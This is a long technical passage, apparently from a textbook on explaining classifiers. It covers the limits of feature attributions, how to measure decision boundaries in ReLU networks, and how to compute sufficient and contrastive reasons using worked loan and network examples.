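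For an additive model, these properties imply that the attribution is the height of the feature's centred curve at the input's value. The height of a curve at a point does not determine its slope there. Suppose the score depends on one feature, the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the input has the value 0. The functions f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all give an attribution of zero, but the first rises, the second falls and the third is constant. Conversely, raising f(x) = x only at values above 0.5 makes the attribution negative without changing the function near the input.

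The theorem extends this argument to many features. Choose any two patterns of behaviour near x, such as "rises with the feature" and "falls with the feature". A test reads the attribution and decides which pattern the model has. Let its sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case probabilities of being right about models with one pattern and models with the other. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

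Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the attribution alone can improve on that trade-off. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by building two models that behave differently near x, then adjusting them farther from x until their attributions are equal.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around x and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The model family must also be rich enough to contain functions with any chosen behaviour near x and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks are. The result is a worst case over all models in the family, so attributions could still be informative about the networks people train in practice.

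Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Slopes and local linear approximations such as LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

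The theorem does not apply in several cases. Attributions are reliable for linear models, because the model family is too simple for the theorem's construction. The slope of the output at x is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the classifier on many changed inputs, which is how one draws an ICE curve for a single feature. Checking several features together takes more runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether small changes to ten pixels shift the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the pixels do.

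### Choosing and checking a curve

An analyst who has to describe a feature's effect can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the output that matters for the question: the class, the probability or the score.
2. If the model is linear or additive, use its own curves. If it has interaction terms, apply the functional ANOVA correction first, state the distribution and show the larger interactions next to the curves.
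3. For any other model, check which values of the feature occur together with which values of the others. If nearly all combinations are realistic, use partial dependence. If a numeric feature is strongly correlated with others, use ALE. If a yes/no feature is constrained, include only rows in which both of its values are possible.
4. Draw centred ICE curves for a sample of rows. If they differ in shape, look for regions in which they agree, and report the heterogeneity that remains.
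5. Recalculate the curve from different random halves of the rows and, for ALE, with different numbers of intervals. Features of the curve that change between these versions are not reliable.
6. Take some realistic inputs that played no part in drawing the curve, change the feature by a realistic amount and compare the actual change in output with the change the curve predicts. Report the largest differences as well as the average.

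An analyst with a question about one applicant can skip the average and draw that applicant's ICE curve. The analyst needs a proof to support a claim about every applicant, even if the curve passes all these checks.

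## Describing and measuring the decision boundary

A feature can raise or lower a classifier's score without changing the decision, because the class changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary. If there are only two numeric features, we can plot the boundary and see every decision at once. This isn't possible with hundreds of features, so analysts calculate the pieces of the boundary or measure its distance from an input, its curvature and its size.

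### Two classes and many classes

If a two-class classifier compares a continuous score with zero, the score is zero at every boundary point, because inputs of both classes lie arbitrarily close to each such point. However, a point where the score is zero is not always on a boundary. For example, if the score is x² and the classifier approves whenever the score is at least zero, the score is zero at x = 0, but the classifier approves every input and so has no boundary.

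With more than two classes, the classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the largest. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between each pair of classes as the set of points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one class to the other. The boundary of the whole classifier is the union of these pairwise boundaries.

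At a boundary point, two classes must tie for the highest score. Suppose classes A, B and C have the scores 0, x and y. B and C tie along the whole line x = y, but A has the highest score where x and y are negative, so only the half where they are positive belongs to the boundary. The boundary between A and B is the half-line x = 0 with y negative, and the boundary between A and C is y = 0 with x negative. The three half-lines meet at the origin.

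### The shape in each model family

| Model family | Pieces of the boundary | Example with two features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One hyperplane, w·x + b = 0 | A straight line |
| Decision tree | Faces of boxes | Horizontal and vertical segments |
| Nearest neighbour | Walls of the cells around stored cases | Segments halfway between two cases of different classes |
| Additive model | Points where b + f1(x1) + … + fm(xm) = 0 | The circle x1² + x2² = 1 |
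| ReLU network | Flat pieces joined at their edges | Straight segments that meet at corners |

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box, because every test on the path to it limits one feature. A face between two boxes belongs to the boundary only if the two leaves have different classes. Each face is perpendicular to a feature axis, so a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. The same is true of tree ensembles and of additive models whose curves are constant over intervals.

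A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 divides the input space into cells, one for each stored case, and each cell contains the inputs closest to its case. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells of different classes. For larger k, the vote can change only where one stored case replaces another among the k nearest, so every point on the boundary is still equally far from two stored cases.

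### Counting the boundary for yes/no features

With yes/no features, each boundary pair contains exactly one approved applicant, so we can find all the pairs by going through the five applicants the lender approves.

| Approved applicant | Single losses that lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| Income, history | Income; history |
| Income, history, collateral | Income; history |
| Income, history, guarantor | Income; history |
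| All four features | Income |
| Income, collateral, guarantor | Income; collateral; guarantor |

The table lists five boundary pairs for income, three for history, and one each for collateral and the guarantor. Dividing each count by 8 gives that feature's partial dependence effect, because the lender's rule is monotone.

Three applicants do not belong to any boundary pair. They have neither income nor history, and at most one of the other two features. Each needs two changes to get a loan.

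### A small ReLU network

A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. Consider a network with two inputs and two such units that approves if the score

s(x, y) = max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − 1

is positive. The two units divide the plane into four regions, and the score is linear in each.

| Region | Score | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x and y positive | x + y − 1 | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
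| Only x positive | x − 1 | Half-line x = 1 with y negative |
| Only y positive | y − 1 | Half-line y = 1 with x negative |
| Neither positive | −1 | None |

At (−1, −1) both units are off, so small changes in the features do not affect the score and its gradient is zero. Raising x from −1 to 1 still reaches the boundary, which is at a distance of exactly 2, so someone who relied on the gradient would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters.

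Something similar happens in larger networks. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained image classifiers past the point of best test performance. Far from the boundary, the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) was often so small that the computer returned zero. Methods that follow this gradient to find the boundary therefore tend to fail there.

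In deeper networks, the first layer's units switch on and off along hyperplanes. A unit in a later layer switches along a surface that is flat within each region formed by the earlier layers. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), this surface bends only where it meets the switching surface of an earlier unit. The decision boundary bends in the same way, because the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.

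### Extracting every piece

The regions in which a network is linear are called linear regions. If we can list them all, we can calculate the boundary exactly. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, list them by moving from each region to its neighbours. With an extra step for the boundary (step 3), the procedure is:

1. Run the network on any input and record which units are on.
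2. Keep this on/off pattern fixed. The score is now a linear function w·x + b, and each unit contributes one linear inequality that an input must satisfy to have the same pattern. Together the inequalities describe the region.
3. Find the largest and smallest values of w·x + b in the region by linear programming. If they have opposite signs, the part of the region where w·x + b = 0 is a piece of the boundary.
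4. For each inequality, check whether it forms a wall of the region or already follows from the others. Crossing a wall switches one unit and leads to a neighbouring region.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new region until there are none left.

This procedure starts from (−1, −1) in the small network and finds no boundary in the first region. It then crosses the wall x = 0, finds the half-line x = 1, and continues until it has visited all four regions.

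Each region is fairly simple. Gaines and Bi prove that, with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however large the network is. This holds for all weights except a set with probability zero. The difficulty is the number of regions. The table gives the average number for networks with 16 units in each hidden layer, trained on synthetic data.

| Hidden layers | Regions with 4 inputs | Regions with 5 inputs |
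|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

For one hidden layer of m units, the number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). With m = 16 and d = 4, this is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517.

Gaines and Bi could not list all the regions of a network with 128 units that predicts California house prices from eight inputs. They stopped the search after 8 million regions. The same happened with the last two layers of an image classifier, even though these layers received only ten numbers.

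Trained networks have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum, as *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) notes, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even counting the regions is computationally hard.

### Avoiding some of the work

Another way to find the regions is to start with one large box and cut it along each unit's switching surface in turn. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that this repeats calculations, because neighbouring regions share edges and corners. Berzins therefore stores only corners and edges. For each unit, the program runs the network at all corners and finds the edges where the unit is on at one end and off at the other. It calculates the switching point by linear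 interpolation, splits the edge there and connects the new corners. The method takes seconds for millions of corners and edges on an ordinary graphics card, but it is impractical for more than eight inputs.

An analyst who needs only the boundary can discard much of this structure early. They can drop an edge if each remaining unit, including the final score, has the same sign at both ends, because no later unit will cut it. Berzins used this test to reduce the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228 in a two-input network that represents the outline of a rabbit. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) also shows that some of the corners, and the signs of the units at each, are enough to reconstruct the boundary.

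Berzins also describes Analytical Marching, a method for surfaces in three dimensions. It starts on one piece of the boundary and crosses that piece's edges to reach adjacent pieces, so it visits only regions that the boundary passes through. If the boundary consists of several separate surfaces, the method needs a starting point on each.

*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that divides the input space only where a particular question requires it. The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the network's output in each part of the space. If the bounds answer the question for a part, the program leaves that part whole. Otherwise, it splits the part and tightens the bounds. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if the computing budget runs out, "unknown". This saves work when a question concerns a small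 neighbourhood, but a question about all inputs may still require a huge number of splits.

### Slices and flattened pictures

Exact extraction remains feasible for a network with thousands of inputs if we restrict the inputs to a plane. We choose an input p and two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and consider only inputs of the form p + au + cv. On this plane, the network is a ReLU network with two inputs, a and c. SplineCam extracts the exact boundary on such a slice, and Berzins's program did the same kind of two-dimensional extraction about 20 times faster on average.

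A slice shows correct distances within its plane, but the boundary may be much closer in other directions. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 100 features and approves if the total is at least 1. The boundary is 0.1 from the origin, in the direction that raises all features equally. In a slice through the origin that varies only two features, the nearest boundary point is 0.71 away, so the boundary looks about seven times farther away than it is.

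A projection flattens all inputs onto a plane instead of selecting those that lie in it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) list three problems with such pictures: different inputs can land on the same spot, distances between inputs change, and a spot can't be traced back to a unique input. If we project the 100-feature classifier onto two of its features, every spot represents both approvals and rejections, since the other 98 features can push the total either way. Any line between the classes in such a picture comes from the choice of plotted inputs or the drawing method.

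Paiton and colleagues show how close the decision boundary comes to an input by drawing slices through directions in which they have found it nearby. Each slice still covers only two directions out of thousands, so the analyst should state in the caption how they were chosen.

### The distance from an input to the boundary

For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary is

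|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For a ReLU network, we can use the w and b of the region that contains x, but the result is not always correct. It is certain to be correct if a ball of that radius around x fits inside the region. Otherwise, the boundary may bend before it reaches the calculated point, or another piece may be closer.

A safer calculation uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the score can change per unit of distance. The score s(x) cannot reach zero within a distance of |s(x)|/L from x, so the class provably stays the same within that radius, called a certified distance. Duan and colleagues calculate L exactly as the length of the longest gradient in any linear region. In the small network, the gradients are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so L = √2.

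| Input | Local formula | Certified distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0.5, −0.1) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| (−1, −1) | Undefined | 0.71 | 2.00 |

For (0.5, −0.1), the local formula gives (1, −0.1), which lies on the boundary, but (0.8, 0.2) on the slanted piece is closer. For (2, 0.2), the formula gives a point in another region, where the score is still positive. At (−1, −1) the gradient is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The certified distance is never too large, but it can be much too small because L describes the steepest region anywhere. Calculating L only for a neighbourhood of the input can improve the certified distance, as long as the certified ball stays inside that neighbourhood.

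The local constants also help identify fragile inputs. Duan and colleagues tested a small network with an attack that changes each input in the direction that increases the loss. The attack succeeded on all 50 inputs with the highest local constants and on 14% of the 50 with the lowest.

For larger networks, analysts can find upper and lower bounds on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. An adversarial example at distance 0.35 proves that the boundary is no farther than that. If a verifier proves that the network assigns the same class to every input within 0.30, the distance lies between 0.30 and 0.35. Trying intermediate distances narrows the gap until the verifier runs out of time.

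Lee and colleagues find inputs near the boundary by searching for small differences between the two highest scores. The difference is useful for guiding a search but is a poor measure of distance to the boundary. In the small network, the score is −1 at both (−1, −1) and (−0.01, −0.01), but their distances are 2 and 0.72.

Like Mullins's coverage, all these distances depend on the units of the features, so they mean little unless the features are on comparable scales.

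### Regions with a proven class

A ball treats all directions alike, but the boundary may be close in one direction and far away in another. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* constructs larger regions in which every input provably has the same class. In the small network, the three inequalities

x < 1, y < 1 and x + y < 1

describe the entire rejection region around (−1, −1). An explanation that gives each feature its own interval could say "x < 0.5 and y < 0.5" or "x < 0.9 and y < 0.1", but no such explanation can cover the whole region, because the limit for one feature depends on the other.

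The method obtains these inequalities from a proof. Let A be the statement that the features have the values of the chosen input, and let B combine a description of the network's calculation with the claim that it gives a different class. A and B contradict each other. A technique called Craig interpolation uses the proof of this contradiction to derive a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only the features. Every input that satisfies the formula must then have the original class.

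*Space Explanations* compares this method with two others on a heart-attack risk network with 13 features and 50 hidden units. The interval method starts from a minimal sufficient reason and widens the fixed values into intervals. The table gives averages per patient.

| Method | Features not fixed at one value | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason | 38% | 13 | 0.08 s |
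| Intervals | 79% | 40 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 1 | 0.04 s |

Interpolation was the fastest method and left no feature fixed, but when its regions were compared with intervals, each included inputs that the other missed. Its formulas were also long, with 51 inequalities on average. Removing all unnecessary inequalities from one version left about four, which a doctor could read, but took 17 seconds per patient. This simplification exceeded the two-hour limit per dataset for a network with three hidden layers that estimates obesity and for another that recognises handwritten digits.

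The choice of interpolation method also affects the region. One version returned a region that contained only the original patient. Another produced regions that filled the whole picture when projected onto two features, even though they did not cover all inputs. To draw the boundary for two features, such as age and blood pressure, the program can hold the other features at the patient's values and generalise only those two. The picture is then a slice that applies to patients who share the other 11 values.

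### How close and how curved the boundary is near images

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around 100 test images from the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared ordinary networks with networks of the same design also trained on adversarial examples. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the class, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They also sampled random directions between these 50 and searched along each for the boundary.

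The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one after image changes of a given Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy is higher in the tenth direction because the boundary is farther away.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
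| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

A change of length 0.25 is equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.0045, or little more than one of the 256 brightness levels. For most images, the ordinary network had a boundary within this distance in at least ten perpendicular directions. Between those directions, the distance to the boundary usually varied smoothly, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on narrow spikes of the boundary.

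In the paper's results, adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images, although the abstract describes the distances as reduced. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design did.

These distances are upper bounds, because the search may miss a closer boundary point, but they are enough to show that the ordinary network's boundary is close. The larger distances after adversarial training are weaker evidence that the boundary is farther away, since the search might work less well on those networks. Ruling this out would require a verifier. The averages for random directions also leave out cases where the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values. In some subspaces this excluded up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The 50 directions are also a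 small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used the boundary between the correct class i and another class j, where the difference between their scores is zero:

Fij(x) = fi(x) − fj(x) = 0.

Each point of a smooth boundary has a set of perpendicular principal directions, each with its own curvature. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so a larger circle is flatter. Here, curvature is positive if the boundary bulges towards the image and negative if it bends away. The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces with zero curvature and bends only at their edges, where the formula does not apply. The researchers therefore trained networks with smoother units for this part of the study.

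They examined 50 images and ten directions per image. At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the ordinary network, the average curvature near the images was negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the directions in which it was closest. A linear approximation is accurate over a longer distance when the boundary is flatter. However, the ReLU example shows that an analyst still has to check whether another piece of the boundary is closer.

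### The size of the boundary

A decision boundary's size is its length in a two-dimensional input space, its area in three dimensions, and its volume in higher dimensions. A boundary with many folds has a larger volume than a smooth one in the same space, so Burfitt and colleagues use volume to measure a network's complexity.

The size of a decision boundary can be estimated from the layer of points within a small distance ε on either side of it. The volume of this layer is about 2ε times the size of the boundary. In the square where x and y run from 0 to 1, the boundary of the small network is a diagonal of length 1.41. About 2.8% of random points in the square lie within 0.01 of it, and dividing 0.028 by the layer's thickness of 0.02 gives 1.4. The sampling error depends on the number of points and not on the number of dimensions, so the method also works for images.

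For each of 100,000 random points, Burfitt and colleagues used a fast attack to look for a class change within ε. The attack can miss the boundary, so the result is a lower bound. The attack limits the largest change to any one pixel value, whereas the formula for the thickened boundary uses Euclidean distance. They argue that the ratio between these distances is nearly constant in high dimensions, so the estimate differs only by a constant factor. Their formula puts the Euclidean distance at about 0.8 times the largest change to a pixel value, but the Euclidean distance can never be the smaller of the two. For a randomly oriented flat boundary in n dimensions, the ratio is about √(2n/π), or 44 for CIFAR-10 images. Their argument still holds because it only requires the ratio to be nearly constant.

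Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets with different rates of dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training to prevent overfitting. They repeated each setting with ten random starts. They measured volume around the training images and around boundary points on the lines between training images of different classes.

In convolutional networks, the decision boundary's volume around the training images was generally lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Its volume between classes usually rose with the dropout rate, so better accuracy did not mean a smaller boundary everywhere.

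Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. As dropout increased on handwritten digits, the volume between classes fell with one training algorithm and rose with another. Burfitt and colleagues still see a link between volume and accuracy, because the best accuracy tended to coincide with a maximum or minimum of one of the two volumes. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since the two volume curves are noisy and have several turning points. A stricter test would be to predict which volume should be smallest at the best dropout rate, and then check the prediction on new datasets.

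## Finding which features settle or change a prediction

An applicant who knows the distance to the decision boundary still does not know which features produced the decision. To find out, we can look for a sufficient reason, whose features guarantee the class, or for a contrastive reason, whose features we can change to get a different one. Formally, a set Y of features is a contrastive reason for the class of input x if

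f(z on Y, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for some input z.

Bassan and colleagues note that a set S of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason.

### The reasons for one approval

The lender approves if x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), where x1 is income, x2 is credit history, x3 is collateral and x4 is a guarantor. For an applicant who has all four, the sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed are, as before, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, because approval requires income and either credit history or both collateral and a guarantor.

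Losing the income leads to rejection, so {x1} is a contrastive reason. An applicant who keeps the income is rejected only if they lose the credit history and either the collateral or the guarantor. The other contrastive reasons are therefore {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}.

All five sets are minimal, which means that each stops working if we drop any one of its features. A minimal reason need not be the smallest one. For example, {x1, x3, x4} is minimal, but {x1, x2} also works and has only two features.

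Minimality is much easier to check. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, points out that trying to remove each feature by itself is enough. If a much smaller part of the set were sufficient, it would stay sufficient as we added features back until only one was missing. For a reason with 20 features, this takes 20 checks instead of about a million. No such shortcut exists for proving that a reason is the smallest, because a smaller one may consist of entirely different features.

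### Why the two kinds of reason always overlap

The table shows which features each sufficient reason shares with each contrastive reason.

| | {x1} | {x2, x3} | {x2, x4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x2} | x1 | x2 | x2 |
| {x1, x3, x4} | x1 | x3 | x4 |

Every cell contains at least one feature, because a sufficient reason and a contrastive reason always share a feature, whatever the classifier and input. Suppose a sufficient reason S and a contrastive reason Y shared none. Some change to the features in Y would alter the class while leaving the features in S fixed, so S would not guarantee the class, which contradicts the assumption that S is sufficient.

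Conversely, if a set S shares a feature with every contrastive reason, the features outside S cannot contain a contrastive reason, so changing them never alters the class and S is sufficient. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. By the same argument, the minimal contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

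We can use this to work out one list from the other. A set that shares a feature with each of {x1}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4} must contain x1 and either x2 or both x3 and x4, which gives the two sufficient reasons above. It follows that a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can alter the class, as with income here. A feature that appears in no minimal sufficient reason also appears in no minimal contrastive reason. For an applicant with only income and history, both lists leave out collateral and the guarantor.

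### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion procedure for nearby inputs also finds a minimal sufficient reason over all inputs if we let each freed feature take any value. For the applicant with all four features, testing them in the order x1, x2, x3, x4 goes as follows.

| Feature we try to free | Can the class change? | Features still fixed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | Yes, without income | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
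| x2 | No, collateral and guarantor are enough | x1, x3, x4 |
| x3 | Yes, without history and collateral | x1, x3, x4 |
| x4 | Yes, without history and guarantor | x1, x3, x4 |

In the reverse order, we can free x4 and then x3, because the credit history is still fixed. We then can't free x2 or x1, so the result is {x1, x2}. Of the 24 possible orders, the 8 that test the history before both the collateral and the guarantor lead to {x1, x3, x4}, and the other 16 lead to {x1, x2}.

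One pass through the features is enough, in any order, because if we cannot free a feature early on, we cannot free it later, when fewer other features are fixed. The analyst can also use the order to exclude a particular feature, provided at least one sufficient reason does not include it. Testing that feature first is then certain to remove it.

The same procedure finds contrastive reasons. We start with all features free to change and fix them one at a time, as long as the class can still change. In the order x1, x2, x3, x4, we can fix the income but not the history as well, because approval would then be certain. We can also fix the collateral but not the guarantor, so the features left free, {x2, x4}, are the contrastive reason.

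### Listing every reason

The overlap between the two kinds of reason also makes it possible to find all of them. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe a method for classifiers in which finding a single reason is fast:

1. Ask a SAT solver for a set of features that meets every contrastive reason found so far and contains no sufficient reason found so far. If there is none, stop.
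2. If the set is sufficient, delete features until it is minimal and record it.
3. If it is not sufficient, the features outside it form a contrastive reason. Shrink this to a minimal one and record it.
4. Go back to step 1.

For the applicant with all four features, a run could look like this.

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | Contrastive: {x1} |
| {x1} | No | Contrastive: {x2, x3} |
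| {x1, x2} | Yes | Sufficient: {x1, x2} |
| {x1, x3} | No | Contrastive: {x2, x4} |
| {x1, x3, x4} | Yes | Sufficient: {x1, x3, x4} |
| None left | | |

The solver runs once for each reason, then once more to confirm the list is complete. An analyst who wants only a few reasons can stop early.

### Linear models

In a two-class linear model, the right order of deletion leads directly to a smallest sufficient reason. Suppose the lender uses the point system

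3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

The applicant with all four features has seven points, two more than necessary. Freeing a feature can lower the score by at most its weight, so we free the features with the smallest weights first. Freeing the guarantor leaves the applicant with at least six points, and freeing the collateral as well leaves at least five. Freeing the history too could leave only three, so we keep it fixed. The result is {x1, x2}, and no smaller reason exists, because freeing any three features could lower the score by at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. Freeing the history first would have used up both spare points and left us with {x1, x3, x4}.

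When we explain an approval, we can leave out any feature the applicant lacks, because gaining it could only raise the score. For a rejection, the missing features are the ones that matter. An applicant with income and collateral has four points, one short of approval. A credit history would add two points and a guarantor one, so either would be enough. The smallest sufficient reason for the rejection is therefore that the applicant lacks both.

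To find the smallest contrastive reason for an approval, we start instead with the feature worth the most points. The applicant with seven points has to lose at least three for the decision to change, and changing income alone can remove that many.

The method works because only one total matters. With three or more classes, the winning class has to stay ahead of every rival, and freeing a feature may reduce its lead over one rival slightly but its lead over another by much more. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), finding the largest set of features to free is then NP-hard.

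The same method works for additive models without interactions if we replace the weight with the drop from the curve's current height to its lowest point. If the model has terms for pairs of features, how much freeing one feature can lower the score depends on which others are free. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) tests, on models with a term for every pair, a method that finds the smallest set of features satisfying a condition stricter than sufficiency. On most datasets, one of two ordinary deletion methods produced shorter reasons on average, although neither guarantees the smallest. A guarantee of the smallest set is therefore useful only if it applies to the condition the analyst needs.

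### Unnecessary features on a tree's path

The tests on an input's path through a decision tree determine its class, so they always form a sufficient reason, but often not a minimal one. For example, the lender's tree tests income, credit history, collateral and guarantor in turn, and it approves an applicant who has everything except a credit history, or (1, 0, 1, 1). The path includes x2 = 0, so using it as an explanation would list the lack of a credit history among the reasons for approval. But the applicant would also get the loan with a credit history, so {x1, x3, x4} is sufficient.

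To remove such features, we compare the applicant with every path that leads to the other class and note where they conflict. The tree has three rejecting paths, which conflict with this applicant on income, collateral and the guarantor respectively. None conflicts on the credit history, so we can drop it.

These conflicts also give us all the contrastive reasons. For the applicant with all four features, the three rejecting paths conflict on {x1}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}, which are the sets we found before. Each leaf of another class contributes at most one minimal contrastive reason, so a tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 1,000 such reasons for any input. The number of sufficient reasons can still be exponential.

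For some functions, every decision tree has a path that includes features unnecessary to explain the prediction. Suppose an office accepts any one of ten documents as proof of identity. Every tree for this rule has a path on which nine documents are missing and the last one checked is present. That document alone is a sufficient reason for acceptance, so the other nine features on the path are unnecessary.

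Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens in trees trained on 67 public datasets with two learning programs: IAI, which is designed to produce interpretable trees, and ITI. They also examined published trees from programs that search for the best small tree.

| Trees | Paths with unnecessary features |
|---|---|
| IAI, at most six levels deep | 32% on average |
| ITI | 47% on average |
| Four published optimal sparse trees | 55% to 75% |

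The affected paths covered 20% of the input space on average for IAI and 38% for ITI, but results varied widely between datasets. In one IAI tree 86% of the paths were affected, while in another, used to recognise handwritten digits, none were. In one published tree, two of the five features on a path were enough to settle the prediction. In a much deeper ITI tree, a path of length 40 had sufficient reasons with five or six features, partly because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

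Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not consider decision trees interpretable if that means their explanations are short. Marques-Silva accepts that a longer reason is still correct, but argues that it can draw attention to features that do not matter. Removing the unnecessary features from all paths took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree and 0.29 seconds per ITI tree. Because this is so fast, the measurements are a good argument against showing people the raw path, but not against using trees.

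In a rule list, the rule that makes a prediction may not mention every feature needed to explain it. For example, a lender might apply these rules in order: "income and credit history, approve; no income, reject; collateral and guarantor, approve; otherwise reject". The third rule approves an applicant who has income, collateral and a guarantor but no credit history. Collateral and a guarantor are not a sufficient reason for the approval, and the explanation must include income, because the second rule would reject an applicant without it.

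### Neural networks

For a neural network, each deletion requires a proof, usually from a verifier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes this version of the procedure for inputs within a chosen distance of x.

A single query to the verifier can take exponential time, so verifiers stop after a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* illustrates the consequences with a small, nine-feature breast cancer classifier. When a query times out, the usual approach keeps the feature fixed, while the paper's alternative marks it as unknown and lets it vary in later queries.

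| Feature | Usual approach | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | Freed | Freed |
| x6 | Kept, class can change | Kept, class can change |
| x7 | Kept, timeout | Unknown, timeout |
| x8 | Freed | Kept, class can change |
| x9 | Kept, timeout | Kept, class can change |

The usual approach returns {x6, x7, x9}, which is a sufficient reason, but x7 and x9 may be unnecessary. The alternative returns the larger set {x6, x7, x8, x9} and separates the three features for which it found a change of class from the one it could not decide.

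On a large image classifier, with about 230,000 ReLU units and a limit of one minute per query, the usual approach ran for hours per image without finding a single change of class, so it could not show that any pixel in its explanation was necessary. The alternative does find such pixels, because letting the undecided ones vary makes a change of class easier to find, but this also makes its evidence weaker. The usual approach proved that x8 was unnecessary, while the alternative kept x8 only because x7 was also free to vary.

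Checking the features separately and then freeing all those that pass gives wrong results, though it would be faster. The applicant with all four features keeps the loan if either the history or the collateral changes, but not if both do. Querying the verifier about a whole batch of features avoids this error. If the verifier cannot free the batch, the program splits it in half and tries again. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), when the verifier fails to free some features, later queries on the same branch of the search reuse the conflicts it has already learned, so it does not have to derive them again.

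Boumazouza and colleagues choose batches with a version of the greedy method for linear models. Their program, FAME, calculates a linear upper bound on a rival class's lead over the predicted class for any input in the neighbourhood. It then works out the most that freeing each feature could add to this bound, and frees the features that add little as long as the bound shows that no rival can win. Fixing more of the input makes the bound tighter, so the program repeats the calculation with a limit on how many of the remaining features can vary at once.

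The table compares FAME with VERIX+, a leading program that uses an exact verifier, on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). It gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
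| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

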